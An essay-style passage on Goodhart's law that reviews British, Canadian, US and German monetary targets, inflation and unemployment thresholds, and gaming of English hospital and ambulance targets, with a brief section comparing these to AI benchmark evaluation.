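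Two other economists, Artis and Lewis, had proposed that banks had created more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replied that an excess should have appeared in M1 and in households' deposits too, and that companies with unwanted money would not have kept borrowing. The dispute mattered because unwanted money gets spent and pushes up prices, whereas money that people are content to leave on deposit may not. Inflation passed 20% in 1975, which monetarists took as proof that M3 had correctly signalled it. Fforde attributes much of that rise to energy prices and to wages that were partly linked to inflation. One episode isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

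### What Goodhart had seen by 1975

In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that by 1975 the statistical relationships had broken down in many countries, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measure of money each central bank had chosen to target. The law is based on this observation, which is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Few published money targets had existed long enough by 1975 to change anyone's behaviour. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) says West Germany published the first in late 1974, followed by the United States, Switzerland and Canada in 1975 and Britain in July 1976. Denis Healey, the Chancellor who published the British target, later wrote that officials had been working to undisclosed ones since 1973. *The Evolution of British Monetarism* (Davies, 2012) says historians disagree over whether an unpublished objective existed from 1971. Even if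 it did, banks and depositors could not have responded to a target they did not know about.

Goodhart also says that countries tended to choose the measure with the most stable record. The regressional effect alone would then make the chosen measure less stable afterwards, even without pressure from a target. If five measures are equally unreliable, the one that fit best over the past eight years did so by luck and will probably fit worse over the next eight.

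In another sense, using the relationship for control did help to destroy it. Officials' trust in the equations strengthened the case for removing the lending limits that were in place when the equations were estimated. Banks behaved differently once the limits were gone, as one would expect from the Lucas critique.

### Sterling M3 from 1976 to 1987

By the time Britain had a published target, the Bank's economists knew that they had no reliable equation for it. Hotson, who joined the Bank in 1978, quotes an internal note from 1977 that had found no "obvious simple, single equation" for M3. The relationship for M1 looked reasonably stable at the time. The government preferred the broad measure because of an accounting identity:

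growth in sterling M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending + net inflows from abroad.

A target for sterling M3 therefore put pressure on the government to limit its borrowing, which was what worried investors. Healey published the target during a currency crisis, mainly to calm the markets. Davies argues that investors followed the money figures because they believed the authorities would act on them, and that investors could share this belief even if economists disagreed about what money did.

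In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set target ranges for money-supply growth that fell over four years. The table compares those ranges with the ones the government later set, using figures from Hotson, Davies and the parliamentary record.

| Financial year | Range planned in March 1980 | Range set for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980/81 | 7–11% | 7–11% |
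| 1981/82 | 6–10% | 6–10% |
| 1982/83 | 5–9% | 8–12% |
| 1983/84 | 4–8% | 7–11% |
| 1985/86 | None | 5–9%, suspended in October 1985 |
| 1986/87 | None | 11–15% |

Sterling M3 grew faster than its range allowed through the summer and autumn of 1980. Following the target literally would have meant raising interest rates. The government instead cut them from 17% to 16% in July, 14% in November and 12% the following March, because the economy was in a steep recession and the pound had risen sharply. Inflation peaked at 22% in May 1980 and had fallen to 13% by the following January. Hotson recalls that Gordon Richardson, the Bank's Governor, compared sterling M3 to a garden thermometer that shows warm weather when there is frost on the ground.

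Some of the overshoot came from the end of the "corset", a control on the growth of banks' balance sheets. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, dates it from the end of 1973 to June 1980. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, banks could avoid the corset by arranging deposits and loans abroad, outside sterling M3. When the corset ended, this business came back and sterling M3 jumped. Fforde describes the restraint achieved by such controls as increasingly "cosmetic".

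The government also measured each new range from wherever sterling M3 had ended up. In the 1981 Budget speech, the Chancellor based the next range on the actual figure for that February (Hansard, 1981). Suppose money starts at 100 and grows by 16% in a year when the target range is 7–11%. A range of 6–10% from the new level allows between 123 and 128 after the second year. If money had kept to both ranges, it would have ended between 113 and 122. Money could therefore meet the second year's target and still be above the path first announced.

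The government could also meet the range by overfunding, which meant selling more debt than it needed to finance its borrowing. For example, sterling M3 might stand at £100 billion while the government borrows £10 billion and bank lending to companies rises by £12 billion. With no flows from abroad, selling £10 billion of government debt outside the banks would leave sterling M3 growing by 12%, above a range of 7–11%. Selling £13 billion would reduce growth to 9%, although companies would have borrowed the same amount from the banks. The Bank of England then used the surplus cash to buy short-term company debt from the banks, which helped them to go on lending.

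Overfunding had some real effect, since investors ended up holding bonds instead of more easily spent deposits. But it changed the target figure far more than it changed companies' access to credit. Nigel Lawson, by then Chancellor, announced the end of overfunding in 1985. Sterling M3 started to exceed its target range, and in October he announced what the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1985) calls the "effective suspension" of the target.

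The government had also been changing which measures it targeted. Hansard (1982) records the decision to apply one range to sterling M3, M1 and a still broader measure called PSL2. Hotson notes that Lawson dropped M1 and PSL2 in 1984, when both were growing too fast, and added M0, which is mostly cash. The sterling M3 range for 1986/87 was much higher, but growth exceeded even 15%, so the government set no range for broad money in 1987. Hansard (1987) shows that it kept a range of 2–6% for M0.

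### Canada and the United States

Canada met its money-supply targets for several years but still failed to control inflation. The Cleveland Fed's *Canada's Money Targeting Experiment* (1998) describes a plan, announced in November 1975, to lower the growth of M1 gradually. Inflation had just passed 10%. According to Monetary Frameworks, a site that classifies countries' monetary policies, the Bank of Canada met its target ranges from 1976 to 1980. Inflation fell at first, but it rose again from 1977 and was back above 10% by the early 1980s. By contrast, in Britain in 1980, money growth exceeded its target range while inflation fell.

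M1 then became misleading in a different way. Canadian banks began to offer companies services that let them keep less money in ordinary accounts, and households savings accounts that allowed cheques but did not count towards M1. *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy*, a conference discussion published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimates that these changes lowered the demand for M1 by about 15%. At the same income, a 15% fall in money holdings raises velocity by about 18%, so low M1 growth no longer meant that policy was tight.

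The Bank of Canada withdrew its M1 target in November 1982. Its Governor, Gerald Bouey, said, "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us." Courchene (1982), in *Recent Canadian Monetary Policy*, gives a less flattering account, in which the Bank had already given up its gradual approach in 1981 to pursue an exchange-rate goal. Both accounts could be true, but if Courchene is right, the failure of M1 was not the only reason the Bank dropped the target.

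The US Federal Reserve tried to fix its money-supply measures while it was using them. In October 1979 it put much more weight on controlling the money supply, and in 1980 it split M1 in two. M1-A contained cash and ordinary checking accounts, and M1-B also included new accounts that paid interest and allowed cheques. Banks nationwide could offer these accounts from the start of 1981. Moving money into one from a checking account lowered M1-A and left M1-B unchanged, while moving it from a savings account raised M1-B and left M1-A unchanged.

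Neither customer had necessarily decided to spend more or less. The Federal Reserve therefore also published a version of M1-B adjusted for such transfers, which depended on its estimates of where the money had come from. In 1982 it dropped M1-A and renamed M1-B as M1. The new M1 covered more of the accounts people used for payments, but it also included balances they would previously have regarded as savings, so its past relationship with spending might no longer hold.

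### Evasion, new accounts or a weak relationship

Evasion is the explanation closest to the popular version of Goodhart's law. It certainly happened under the corset, and the jump in sterling M3 after the corset ended shows roughly how important it was. But the banks were avoiding a restriction on their own growth. Evasion also can't explain why the M3 equation failed in 1972, when the lending limits had gone and the corset did not yet exist.

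New competition fits that failure much better, and it accounts for the gap between M1 and M3. Hacche points out that after Canada passed a similar banking reform in 1967, its measures of money behaved much as Britain's did after 1971. Canada had no published money target until 1975. Britain's M1 equations also failed in the early 1980s, after banks started to pay interest on current accounts, even though the government's main target had been sterling M3, not M1.

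Deregulation was not essential either. According to the Boston discussion, it had nothing to do with the Canadian innovations of the early 1980s. High inflation and high interest rates gave people a reason not to leave money in accounts that paid no interest, whatever the rules were.

There is also good evidence that the old relationship was weaker than it had looked. Money, incomes and prices all rose during the 1960s, and two series that both trend upwards will appear closely related even if neither affects the other. Hacche reduced this problem by studying quarterly changes. The M3 equation then explained only about 56% of the variation, and the effect of income on M3 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, even in the years before the reform. Versions fitted to the levels of the series looked far more impressive but forecast worse.

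New kinds of deposit probably contributed most to the breakdown, and the weakness of the original estimates left officials unable to judge its extent. Statistical tests can't establish much more, since each country had few years of data and several changes at once. One equation did survive. Hotson recalls that the Bank's most robust estimate related the demand for banknotes to consumer spending, and the Bank used it to plan printing. It may have survived because nobody was trying to control the economy with it, or because nobody could start paying interest on banknotes, but we can't tell which from its survival alone.

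### Similarities to AI benchmarks

The British record supports treating drift as a separate problem from gaming. Depositors who moved their savings to a better account changed the meaning of M3 without knowing or caring that officials were watching it. Similarly, a better scaffold can change the meaning of a coding score even if its makers only wanted a more useful product. Comparing several measures helped locate the problem in 1974, because M3 was distorted in a way that M1 was not. Benchmark users could do the same by keeping a few related tests whose results carry no consequences.

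Banks and depositors gained nothing when sterling M3 met its target range, whereas AI developers often want a particular benchmark score. Financial innovation could push a monetary measure either way, and it raised M3 in Britain and lowered M1 in Canada. When a model must meet a threshold to be accepted, its developers have reason to keep the flaws that help it pass and fix the ones that don't, so the errors will tend to favour passing.

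A better parallel for the developer is the British government. Like an AI company that publishes a safety limit and tests its own models, it set the target range, could alter the figure, decided when to change the measure and reported on its own success. Investors could punish a government they no longer believed by refusing to buy its debt, and Hotson thinks this pressure made the early targets useful even without a sound equation behind them. In 1977, for example, Healey stopped holding down the pound when doing so threatened the money target. xAI missed its published limit on dishonesty twice in 2025 without any comparable penalty.

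AI testers have one clear advantage over central bankers because they can run an old model on a new test, while nobody could rerun the 1960s under the banking rules of 1972. But British officials could observe inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate directly, and in 1980 they saw from these that sterling M3 was misleading. A tester who uses a benchmark to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has much less to check the result against, and the most direct evidence would come only after an attack.

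## Ranges, stated assumptions and conditional thresholds in central banking

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set a target for money growth every year from 1975 to 1998 and missed almost half of them. It still kept inflation lower than in nearly every other industrial country, and its reputation survived. Britain's money targets lost their credibility within about a decade. Both countries published target ranges, so ranges alone can't explain the difference. The Bundesbank also published the assumptions behind its numbers and checked them in public.

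### The Bundesbank's sum

The Bundesbank started from the identity MV = PY, which links money and velocity to prices and output. As Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues explain in *Opting Out of the Great Inflation* (2013), it calculated each year's target as

target money growth = acceptable inflation + growth in potential output − change in velocity.

Potential output is what an economy could produce with normal use of its workers and equipment. Velocity was falling, so subtracting its change raised the target. Schmid (1999), in *Monetary Targeting in Practice*, attributes the fall to people using money as a store of value and to foreigners hoarding German banknotes.

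In December 1996 the Bundesbank set a target for the next two years, and a year later it repeated the calculation. The table uses figures from the Bundesbank's *Review of monetary targeting in 1997-8* (1998).

| Component | December 1996 | December 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable inflation | 1½–2% | 1½–2% |
| Growth in potential output | Just over 2% | 2% |
| Allowance for falling velocity | 1% | 1% |
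| Target for growth in M3 | About 5% | About 5% |
| Range for the coming year | 3½–6½% | 3–6% |

If "just over 2%" means 2.1% and acceptable inflation is at the midpoint of its range, the first sum is 1.75 + 2.1 + 1 = 4.85, or about 5%, and the second is 4.75. The Bundesbank kept the 5% target because its estimates of potential output were too imprecise for such a small revision to matter. But it acknowledged that 5% now looked generous and lowered the range by half a point. An outsider could check or dispute each step. For example, an economist who put potential growth at 1.5% could calculate that the target should be nearer 4%.

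The Bundesbank also reviewed its target every summer. In July 1997, its *Review of the monetary target* (1997) attributed M3 being above the range until May to a rush of borrowing at the end of 1996, before tax changes on property in eastern Germany. The Bundesbank checked the three assumptions again and kept the target, and M3 growth ended the year at 4.7%.

Like the British government with sterling M3, the Bundesbank did not subtract the previous year's overshoot from the new target. But it justified this by saying that much of the extra money was in savings accounts that people were using as long-term investments, so they were unlikely to spend it soon.

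The assumptions changed over the years too. According to Schmid, the Bundesbank first allowed for falling velocity in its 1988 target, adding half a point, and raised this to a full point for 1994. Until 1984 it used a rate of "unavoidable" inflation, which it always set below the rate it expected. It then adopted a ceiling of 2%, which it changed to 1½–2% for 1997.

### Why the misses did little harm

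Beyer and colleagues count 13 of the Bundesbank's 24 money-growth targets as met and 11 as missed, ten of them through overshoots. Their count is lenient because it treats the 1980, 1981 and 1991 targets as met. Growth fell slightly short of the range in 1980 (4.9% against 5–8%) and 1981 (3.5% against 4–7%). In 1991, growth of 5.2% was inside the original range but above the lower one that the Bundesbank adopted in the middle of the year. On a strict reading, the Bundesbank met only 10 targets.

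Beyer and colleagues report that inflation averaged 3.4% in the years when the Bundesbank met its money-growth target and 2.6% in the years when it missed. In 1981 it met the target and inflation was 6.3%. In 1986 money grew by 7.7%, far above the target range of 3.5–5.5%, and prices fell slightly. Money affects prices with a delay, so these figures can't show whether the targets worked. They do show why Germans could treat a miss as unimportant, since misses often came in years when prices were stable.

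Schmid, who worked at the Bundesbank, thinks the bank's explanations protected its credibility. From the start, the bank had made clear that the money target was a means to stable prices and that it would accept a miss that did not threaten them. Having to justify each miss in public made it harder for the bank to drift from that goal. The bank also rarely changed its method. For 1988 it replaced its original measure of money, which gave too much weight to banknotes, with M3. The switch followed two overshoots and could have looked like a way to avoid another miss, but the Bundesbank overshot the new target as well.

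The economist Jürgen von Hagen gives a more political explanation in a comment published with Schmid's paper. Members of the Bundesbank's council disagreed about what monetary policy could do, and each camp could read the first target as support for its own view. The target also made clear to the public that the Bundesbank was responsible for inflation and the government for employment, which reduced the pressure to print money when unemployment rose.

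Other causes are hard to rule out from one country's history. The law had protected the Bundesbank from government instructions since 1957, and many Germans had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 and again in the currency reform of 1948. Beyer and colleagues describe a "stability culture" in which the public sided with the central bank. A bank with that much support might have survived missing its targets even without publishing any assumptions.

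Schmid also argues that almost 24 years of German money targets count against the general validity of Goodhart's law, but this claims too much. Germany had freed bank interest rates in 1967 and abolished exchange controls in the late 1950s, so it had already been through the kind of reform that disrupted M3 in Britain. Bernanke and Mihov's *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* (1997) found that, for a given forecast of inflation, German policy responded very little to forecasts of money growth. If that is right, the relationship between money and prices survived partly because the Bundesbank rarely used money growth to guide policy.

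Schmid argues that money growth mattered because it helped the Bundesbank judge future inflation. In the 1990s The Independent criticised the bank for giving it too much weight. The newspaper described the Bundesbank as trapped by the credibility attached to M3, and argued that it had cut interest rates too cautiously while M3 overstated the threat of inflation. A central bank that has told people for years to watch a number can find it hard to say that the number is wrong.

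### Targets for inflation itself

Most central banks now target inflation rather than the money supply. New Zealand adopted the first inflation target in 1989, and by one count 35 of the 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had one by 2020. An inflation target does not depend on a forecast of velocity. If people start to hold more money, a central bank with an inflation target can supply the extra money, while one with a money target must either miss its target or slow the economy.

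Inflation is also harder to distort than a money measure. Banks could lower M1 by offering a new kind of account, but they can't lower consumer prices that way. A price index is still a proxy for the cost of living. Schmid cites Bundesbank research suggesting that the German index overstated inflation by about three-quarters of a percentage point a year. Governments can also move an index directly by changing sales taxes or regulated prices.

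The main difficulty is that interest rates take about two years to have most of their effect on inflation. A miss today may be due to an old decision or to a jump in oil prices that no central bank could have prevented. Britain's target is 2% at all times, but the rules allow the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee to take longer to bring inflation back after a large shock. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below 2%, the Bank's Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Committee plans to do.

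Inflation of 2.9% still misses the target but doesn't require a letter, so the one-point margin is not a range of equally acceptable results. The margin separates the number the Bank aims for from the number at which it must explain a miss, which a single range can't do.

The requirement to write a letter carries no automatic penalty, and inflation can stay off target for a long time. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) reports that inflation had been above 2% for about 90% of the time since 2007 and above 3% for almost half of it. The reasons included higher energy prices, a weaker pound and increases in value-added tax. If a Governor has to write repeatedly, each letter may attract less attention than the last.

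The hardest test of inflation targets began in 2021. British inflation stayed above 3% from August 2021 to March 2024 and peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, the same month euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6%. Energy prices and shortages caused much of the rise. The Bank of England raised its main interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% in under two years, and the European Central Bank (ECB) made what the Bundesbank (2023) calls decisive increases. Euro-area inflation had fallen to 2.3% by February 2025, according to *Inflation and Monetary Policy* (2025) by the German savings banks' association (DSGV).

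The inflation targets survived a miss of nine percentage points, whereas Britain had suspended its sterling M3 target after much smaller misses. The Kronberger Kreis (2024), a group of German economists, studied the ECB's strategy after the surge in inflation and still considered a target close to 2% reasonable. They wanted the ECB to look at more measures of inflation and pay more attention to money growth, but not to replace the target. People could still want 2% inflation however badly the target was missed, while few had ever wanted a particular rate of money growth for its own sake.

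The targets' survival does not prove that they brought inflation down. Energy prices fell back, and a central bank with no published target might have raised interest rates just as far. Tolerating temporary misses is also risky, because policymakers may not recognise in time that a miss is not temporary. In 2021 the ECB adopted a strategy that, according to the Bundesbank (2021), could involve a temporary period of inflation "moderately above target". Within months, inflation had gone far beyond that.

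### Points, bands and ranges

Inflation targets come in three main forms. A point target is a single number, such as 2%. Some central banks add a tolerance band, such as 2% plus or minus one percentage point, but still aim for the midpoint. Others set a range, such as 1–3%, and treat the whole range as the target.

Economists disagree about which form of inflation target best keeps people's expectations of inflation steady. A range might make expectations less steady because it lets the central bank aim anywhere inside it, or steadier because the bank will miss a range less often than a point and so keep more of its credibility.

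Ehrmann (2021), in *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, tested both ideas on ten advanced and ten emerging economies, with data from three years before each country adopted its target to February 2020. He measured how far professional forecasts made each July moved with the latest inflation figure. If people trust a target, a bad month should hardly affect what they expect for next year. He left out the early years of each target, until inflation had settled near it, to avoid penalising countries that adopted a target while inflation was still high.

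Before countries adopted inflation targets, each extra percentage point of current inflation was associated with an extra 0.64 points in the forecast for the next year. Afterwards the figure was 0.45 under point targets, 0.41 under tolerance bands and 0.22 under ranges. Inflation was equally likely to be more than a point from the middle of the target under all three, so better control of inflation doesn't explain the differences between them.

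In advanced economies with point targets, forecasts became about 65% more sensitive to current inflation when inflation had repeatedly been far from the target. With bands or ranges, their sensitivity fell or barely changed. In emerging economies, however, it did more damage when inflation left a range than when it missed a point target. Forecasters disagreed much more about future inflation once it had moved outside the range.

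The study compares countries that chose their own targets, so it can't establish that the form of the target caused the difference. Among emerging economies, those that later adopted ranges already had steadier expectations. Advanced economies that chose ranges started with less steady expectations than the others and improved the most. This is better evidence for ranges, but countries that start badly also have the most room to improve. The categories also overlap. New Zealand has a range but has emphasised its midpoint since 2012, which makes it much like a point target with a band.

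Another study published later that year, Grosse-Steffen's *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations* (2021), favours point targets. It measured how many forecasts for two to six years ahead fell close to the middle of the target in 29 countries between 2005 and 2020. Both point targets and single numbers combined with a range or band did better than pure ranges. When inflation had been off target for a long time, point targets also did most to prevent a rise in the share of forecasts far above or below the target.

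The two results can both be right, because forecasts can be steady without being close to the target. Suppose forecasters in a country with a 1–3% range always expect 2.8% inflation, whatever inflation has just been, while forecasters in a country with a 2% point target expect 1.9% after a year of 2% inflation and 2.3% after a year of 3%. The range does better in Ehrmann's test because its forecasts are steadier, and the point target does better in Grosse-Steffen's because its forecasts are closer to 2%. Grosse-Steffen's test is also a little unfair to ranges, since a central bank with a 1–3% range has not promised 2%.

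The steady 2.8% in this example is also what critics of ranges fear. The Banque de France warns that people may mistake a range for indifference, even if the central bank is only admitting that it can't control inflation precisely. Long-term expectations could then drift within the range. Grosse-Steffen's results fit this explanation, but he did not observe what forecasters thought the central bank would do. He cites a laboratory experiment in which participants' expectations reached the target faster with a point target than with a range. The experiment is better evidence of cause, though it used a simplified economy.

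A range also creates an edge that people can argue about. With a range of 1–3%, a rise from 2.9% to 3.1% becomes a failure, while a larger rise from 2.1% to 2.9% may pass without comment. Ehrmann describes research showing that a central bank that responds weakly inside its range must respond much more strongly outside it to keep inflation under control. Crossing the edge then has consequences for borrowers, although a difference of 0.2 points in an inflation figure may mean very little.

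A central number with a published tolerance seems the safest choice on this evidence. Forecasters disagreed least under tolerance bands in Ehrmann's study. In Grosse-Steffen's study, long-term forecasts stayed about as close to the target when a number had a range or band around it as when the target was a single point. But the advantage over a plain point target is modest, and all the cross-country evidence is correlational.

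### Unemployment thresholds

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. They then wanted to reassure borrowers that rates would stay low without committing to keep them low forever, so each tied its promise to the unemployment rate.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | December 2012 | August 2013 |
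| Unemployment at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Forecast arrival | During 2015 | Around the third quarter of 2016 |
| Actual arrival | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| Threshold dropped | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| Next rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The Federal Reserve had previously said that rates would probably stay near zero until at least mid-2015, and it presented the new threshold as consistent with that date. The Bank of England gave a probability in its *Inflation Report* (2013), where it said unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of the forecast period as after it. On the day of the announcement, the newspaper City AM turned this into a date with the headline *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*.

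Both promises had escape clauses. The Federal Reserve's promise would lapse if the Fed expected inflation above 2.5% one to two years ahead, or if long-term inflation expectations became less stable. The Bank of England had two similar conditions, which it called knockouts, and a third that would apply if low interest rates were endangering the financial system and regulators could not contain the threat. *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013), a post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, noted that this third condition was one of the few differences from the American version.

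The Bank of England explained how it chose its 7% unemployment threshold. Its staff estimated that unemployment of about 6.5% would put no particular pressure on wages and prices. Since interest rates take time to work, the Committee wanted to reconsider its policy before unemployment fell that far, so it picked a number between 6.5% and the then-current 7.8%. It stressed that reaching 7% would lead it to reassess its policy but would not automatically trigger a rise in rates.

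It also listed the weaknesses of the measure. One is sampling error, since an official figure of 7.0% could mean a true rate between about 6.7% and 7.3%. Another is that the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 630 of every 1,000 adults are working or looking for work, and 49 of them are unemployed, a rate of 7.8%. If six of the unemployed stop looking, the rate falls to 43 out of 624, or 6.9%, which is below the 7% threshold even though no one has found a job.

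Something like this happened in the United States, where the share of adults in the labour force was falling, although many people were also finding jobs. In Britain that share was steady. Output per worker stayed weak there, so employers needed more people to produce the same amount and hired faster than the Bank had expected.

Mark Carney, the Bank's Governor, argued in a letter to the Chancellor that the unemployment threshold was robust to uncertainty about productivity. If productivity recovered, unemployment would fall slowly, the economy would have more room to grow, and rates would stay low for longer. By the same reasoning, rapidly falling unemployment should have been a sign that the economy was running out of room to grow and that rates might have to rise.

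Unemployment did fall rapidly, but inflation, already below 2% in early 2014, had dropped to zero a year later. Cheaper oil explains part of that, but wages were also growing slowly, which suggests the estimate of 6.5% was too high. When the Bank finally raised rates in November 2017, unemployment was 4.3%. Unemployment had reached the threshold about two and a half years early, and the rate rise came more than a year later than the newspaper headline had suggested.

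Unemployment reached 7% without the shortage of workers that this rate was supposed to indicate. The meaning of the number had changed, although nobody had manipulated the unemployment figures or had a reason to.

Both central banks abandoned their thresholds shortly before unemployment reached them. The Federal Reserve replaced its number with a promise to consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. The Bank of England said it would try to use up the economy's spare capacity, which it estimated at 1–1½% of national output, before raising interest rates, and that any rises would be gradual. Spare capacity was closer to what the Committee cared about, but nobody can observe it directly, and the Bank had chosen unemployment partly because estimates of spare capacity were uncertain.

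The Bank of England avoided a worse mistake by not binding itself to raise rates when unemployment fell to 7%. That commitment would have forced it to raise them in the spring of 2014, with inflation below target. But its actual promise, not to raise rates before unemployment reached 7%, lasted only six months, so it was of limited use to a family deciding whether to take out a five-year mortgage.

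Publishing the assumptions helped outsiders see what had gone wrong, because they could compare the 6.5% estimate with what happened to wages and prices. It is less certain whether it also led to better decisions, because neither Britain nor Germany can be compared with a similar central bank that set the same number but kept its reasoning secret.

The Bank had also not prepared for unemployment reaching 7% too soon. All three of its knockouts were reasons to end the promise of low rates early, in case inflation or financial risks appeared while unemployment was still high. It had published no rule for lowering the threshold if its 6.5% estimate turned out to be too high.

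## Targets in hospitals, schools and vehicle testing

In 2004/05, English hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than the government's four-hour limit in their emergency departments. In a national survey of patients, only 77% said the same. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the two figures. Two years earlier, most hospitals had officially reached 90%, while the survey figure was 69%. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but a constant error would not explain the 8-point rise in the survey figure. The official figure was probably too high, but waits had probably become shorter too.

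Death records, national school tests and drivers' fuel receipts can reveal score inflation much as fresh copies of AI benchmarks do, because the people judged by the official figures have no reason to distort these other sources.

### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

From 2001 the British government published a star rating each year for every health service organisation in England. A few key targets counted most, and managers with poor results risked dismissal. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. That target dated from 1996, but some services still managed only 40% in 1999/2000. Once it counted towards the star ratings, in 2002/03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

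Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should tail off smoothly on either side of eight minutes. The records instead showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had moved responses of between eight and nine minutes under the limit. Suppose a service reaches 680 of 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes and another 90 within the following minute. Altering 70 of those 90 records would raise its score from 68% to 75% without any ambulance arriving sooner.

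Services could also influence which calls counted. The share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would get ambulances to most patients sooner but to rural patients later. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later tactic of sending several vehicles to the same call so that one would arrive in time. One in four vehicles turned back before reaching the patient.

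Some hospitals met their targets at the expense of patients whom no target covered. One large hospital shortened the wait for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, its incident reports recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this diversion of effort, which the official waiting figures did not show.

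Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Gaming could have been more or less widespread than these partial checks suggest.

### England against Scotland

England's hospital waiting times can be compared with Scotland's, whereas Bevan and Hood's ambulance figures have no such comparison. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when the UK government gave Scotland control of its health service. England then set a maximum wait of 18 months for non-emergency hospital admission and cut it in steps to six months by December 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee, but did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten managers.

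Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in the two countries between 1997–99 and 2000–04. Subtracting one country's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally. By this method, the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

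Much of that difference came from waits lengthening in Scotland. Propper and colleagues' coefficients imply that the 90th-percentile wait fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland, while the average wait fell by four or five days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland. The result therefore depends heavily on whether English waits would have lengthened as Scottish ones did without the targets. This is plausible, because waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), an earlier paper by the same team, found that English waits improved relative to Scottish ones in both published and unpublished data, but that the comparison was sensitive to which data were used.

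The policy raised non-emergency admissions by about 11%, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. Hospitals therefore do not appear to have shortened waits by treating fewer people or neglecting other patients. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%. Among emergency heart-attack patients, they fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8%.

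Those lower death rates do not show that the targets saved lives. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another, using the share of each hospital's waiting list that would breach the target within three months. Hospitals under more pressure had neither more nor fewer deaths. The evidence supports the narrower claim that shorter waits did not increase deaths among the patients treated.

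The same comparison between hospitals found some manipulation. Each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the target led a typical hospital to admit about 40 more patients a quarter. The hospital also removed 14 more patients from the list and suspended eight more, so their waiting time stopped counting. Some of these 22 patients may no longer have needed treatment or been fit for it. But if all 22 cases were manipulation, they would make up about a third of the 62 extra patients admitted, removed or suspended. Death rates among treated patients can't show what happened to people a hospital removed from its list.

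Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the policy worked. Most people agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have thought the target was worthwhile. The government had announced a series of increasingly strict limits, which gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of making a one-off effort. The government also gave hospitals more money. The results hold after allowing for spending, but reorganising is easier when budgets are growing.

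### The four-hour limit and deaths

Emergency department records also show a spike in visits ending just before four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 to find its cause. Hospitals then had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed this target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

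They first checked for false records. Genuine times in minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, whereas staff who invent times tend to favour some digits. This test suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records, far too few to explain the spike. Most of the patients recorded as leaving just before four hours did leave then.

Estimating the effect on patients was harder, because the target applied to every hospital and there were no systematic records from before it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, then used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened visits in that window by 21 minutes on average, or 8%. Patients whose visits it cut from over four hours to under four hours left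 59 minutes sooner.

They then compared deaths among patients who left after three to four hours with the number expected for that mix of patients. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14%, or about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 29. After a year the reduction was about 3%.

The target also distorted medical decisions. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, but patients did not have significantly more procedures or days in hospital. Hospitals seem to have made many of the extra admissions to end patients' recorded waits. The extra admissions raised the amount the government paid for each patient over 30 days by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues calculate a cost of about $43,000 for each year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts only one year and there are no later costs.

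Two comparisons suggest that faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses in which waits fell most. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England is consistent with this. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

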